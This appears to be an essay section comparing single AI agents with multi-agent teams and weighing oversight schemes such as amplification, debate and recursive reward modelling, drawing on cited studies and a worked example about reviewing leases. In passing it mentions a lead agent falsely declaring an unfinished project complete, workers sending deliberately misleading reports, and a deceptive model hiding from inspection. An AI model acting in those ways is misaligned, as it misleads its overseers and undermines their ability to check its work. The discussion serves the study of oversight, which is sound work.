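In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and limits on total work to isolate the effect of team structure. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a centralised team, a coordinator directed the workers and checked their results. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task as equals until they agreed. Independent workers had no contact with each other, and the system simply joined their answers.

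These are the average scores out of 100 on five of the six sets of tasks, with the scores for independent workers partly calculated from published percentage changes:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 21 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 56 |
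| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 44 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 17 |

On the sixth set, which required using the command line, the centralised team scored 27.8 and the single agent 34.4. A coordinator clearly helped on only one of the six sets.

The reasons for the two extremes are visible in the agents' records. In financial analysis, one worker could study regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations. These jobs barely depended on one another, and together the workers covered more sources than a single agent did. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took an instant to look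 up and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents were unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. They estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams beat a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9, while centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent's score was lower. The statistical model behind the finding explains about 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it.

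The study's best-known numbers are for error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent workers, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Error amplification is an estimate, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work came from coordination failures. It doesn't mean that independent workers gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Across the five tasks in the table, independent workers failed about 61% of the time, single agents 52% and centralised teams 53%. Error amplification did not help predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

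A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. Agents in teams with only a coordinator forgot or left out relevant information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Misunderstood messages, conflicting tasks and similar failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in these teams, but in 12.4% when workers could also message each other directly.

Centralised teams also took 27.7 turns on average, nearly four times as many as single agents. Kim and colleagues report that all systems had equal token budgets, but also that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, even though their success rates were nearly the same. These statements can't both be true if the systems used their budgets in full.

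In amplification, H may coordinate models more capable than H. In web research, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers, in all three companies' models. However, centralised teams of mixed ability scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams that used the strong model throughout. The tests measured only final answers, so they don't show whether a weak coordinator would notice a deliberately misleading report.

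*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined the size of agent teams that build applications. Average token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use rose with every agent added, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) found 14 ways that teams of agents fail, which Kim and colleagues group into poor specifications, agents working at cross-purposes and weak checking. The deployed systems had examples of each. Anthropic's lead agent set a vague task about semiconductors, Cursor's agents blocked one another's access to a file, and Cursor's lead agent declared an unfinished project complete. A single coordinator can help keep agents from working at cross-purposes, but the whole system then depends on how well that one agent sets tasks and checks results.

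Every team in Kim and colleagues' study had a single layer of workers, so we can't tell from the results whether a coordinator would do better than a recursive tree. The results do show that splitting a task can do considerable harm even with one layer.

### The case for a single agent

An agent that delegates part of a task has to decide what the helper needs to know. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* describes an argument by Cognition, which builds coding agents, that having several agents makes it harder to give each one the right context.

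Suppose a company has ten contracts of 10,000 tokens each and wants to know whether any two conflict. A single agent can check by reading all ten, which takes 100,000 tokens. If ten workers read one contract each, no worker sees both sides of a conflict, and the coordinator will notice it only if both workers happen to mention the relevant clauses. The coordinator could instead give every pair of contracts to a worker, but there are 45 pairs, so the workers would read 900,000 tokens, nine times as many as the single agent.

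A single agent can compare any two clauses, even if no one has identified in advance which ones matter. It may still miss the conflict, since models become less accurate as their input grows.

The advantage of using multiple agents also seems to be shrinking as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, subagents improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as single agents. panicdev (2026), in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, quotes Anthropic's account of teams that spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a single agent with better prompts did equally well.

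In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. It suggested letting the main agent load information and tools as it needs them. This resembles expanding references one at a time, except that one agent does all the reading. References can therefore reduce the need for delegation as well as make it easier.

### What a person sees when overseeing the work

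These comparisons measure performance, but iterated amplification is also meant to let people supervise work they can't judge as a whole. Two other proposals for doing this, debate and recursive reward modelling, divide the supervision differently.

In debate, two models argue over an answer until a human judge can settle the dispute by checking one small point, and training rewards the model that wins.

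Recursive reward modelling starts with tasks that people can judge directly. A reward model learns to predict their judgements and provides the score for training an agent. The trained agents then help people judge the next agent, which does a harder task. Unlike amplification, this method requires splitting up only the evaluation of the agent's work, not the work itself.

Suppose a company has 10,000 short leases of 1,000 tokens each and wants to know whether any of them lets the tenant leave when the building is sold. One does, but the system misses it and answers "none". In the recursive version, a top agent uses 100 helpers, each of whom uses 100 more to read one lease apiece. In the one-layer version, 100 workers read 100 leases each. The table assumes that H needs ten minutes for each piece of work in the recursive version:

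| Design | What a person sees | What a person leaves unread | Who is accountable for the missed clause | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive delegation, with H at every point | One lease or up to 100 replies at a time | Nothing, but no one person sees it all | The copy of H who read that lease | About 1,700 hours |
| One human coordinator with AI workers | 100 reports | All the leases | The worker with that batch, or the coordinator for poor instructions | Under two hours, at a minute per report |
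| Debate | The disputed claims and one clause | The other 9,999 leases | The model that answered "none" | Perhaps half an hour per debate |
| Recursive reward modelling | The answer and what the trained assistants found | Any lease that the assistants didn't raise | The agent, its assistants or the reward model | Many short judgements for each round of training |

Only the recursive version uses H's judgement to read every lease. In practice, H would do a small sample of the work and trained models would do the rest, which would cost far less. But a distilled model might then answer for 100 leases in one step, with no copy of H to hold accountable for any mistake.

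Before distillation, the record of a recursive run makes it fairly clear who is responsible for an error. An agent is at fault if its answer is wrong even though all the replies it received were right. In the example, everyone above the worker who read the lease combined the replies correctly. Responsibility is less clear when a caller asked a bad question, because a helper's correct answer can still mislead the caller.

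With one coordinator, the person saves time because each worker has a much larger job. The person can see that worker 38 reported no such clause, but not how it read its 100 leases. A developer can monitor even less. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tracks its agents' patterns of decisions and interaction without reading individual conversations. These patterns can reveal that a worker stopped too early, but not that it misunderstood a clause.

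It's also hard to decide which agent to correct during training. *Kimi K2.5* points out that a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. Moonshot avoided the problem by training only the coordinator. The coordinator therefore learned to work around unreliable subagents, but the subagents didn't learn from their mistakes.

Debate saves the most human time because the opposing model shows the judge where to look. A person checking one lease at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the right one, but an opponent that has read all the leases can take the judge directly to the clause. No person reviews the other leases, so the judge depends on the opponent to find the flaw and point it out. When neither model can find the flaw, as in an obfuscated argument, the judge has no reason to look in the right place. Debate also takes more computation, since two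 models may have to read all 10 million tokens.

Recursive reward modelling can look very similar. Suppose that one agent proposes a plan x and a trained assistant names its most serious weakness, y. Write φ(x, y) if a person decides that the plan is acceptable despite that weakness. The first agent then needs a plan for which

φ(x, y) holds for every weakness y.

This is a debate with two moves. In practice, a person may give a score instead of a yes or no, and several assistants may study different aspects of the plan. The person sees more of the whole result than a judge who follows one dispute, but relies on the assistants to find anything that isn't obvious. If a bad plan gets a high score, an assistant may have missed a weakness, the person may have misjudged it, or the reward model may have learned the wrong thing. Finding out which would take a separate investigation.

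A central reviewer can also become a bottleneck. In Lin's project, all changes at first had to go through one agent that checked their quality and combined them. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, so he removed it. He also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system. Other agents soon repaired most mistakes, and the error rate stayed low and steady.

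That works for a web browser because running broken code usually reveals the fault. It is a poor model for overseeing work whose mistakes stay hidden. If a worker misreads a lease, no error message will reveal the mistake, and no other agent will notice it while doing its own job. A system without a central reviewer would need checks at the lower levels, such as a second worker for each lease, which would double the reading.

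People can also inspect the model itself instead of its work. In one version of amplification that Hubinger discusses, H uses the current model to check each successor for deception before it takes over as helper. Together, H and the current model are at least as capable as the system the successor learned to imitate. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model might still hide, since hiding may be easier than detection. Any of the other designs could include a similar inspection, which would be especially useful where people see little of the work.

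### Which tasks suit which design

A single agent that does the main work itself is usually better for tasks whose steps depend closely on one another. daily.dev's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's guidance, advises against subagents for small tasks, steps that depend on earlier ones, edits to the same file and work that requires agents to communicate. A coordinator can still delegate side tasks. For example, while writing a program, it can ask a subagent to find where the existing code handles passwords, then write the new code itself with the whole design in view.

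Whether a long sequence of steps can be delegated depends on how much information each step requires about the others. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, separate calls could each make one move because the positions of the disks and a short strategy fit into every message. In a large program, however, the next change may depend on decisions spread over thousands of lines, and a summary may leave out the one that matters.

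Deep delegation is more useful when the coordinator can't foresee how to divide the parts. A planner for a web browser may know that someone has to handle page layout without knowing which smaller jobs that involves. A subplanner can find out and divide the work accordingly. Deep delegation also helped in the crafting game from the previous section, for a similar reason: ingredients could require further ingredients.

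References help when agents pass on large results without reading them, whether there is one layer of delegation or ten. They help less when the answer depends on comparing many documents, because one agent still has to see the relevant passages together.

Human oversight may require more layers of delegation than the models need. A person can read perhaps 4,000 tokens in 15 minutes, or 20 reports of 200 tokens each. If each report covers the 4,000 tokens that another person read, one layer of people covers 80,000 tokens. The 10,000 leases contain 10 million tokens. One layer of AI workers can cover them in the example above, but people working in 15-minute pieces would need three layers.
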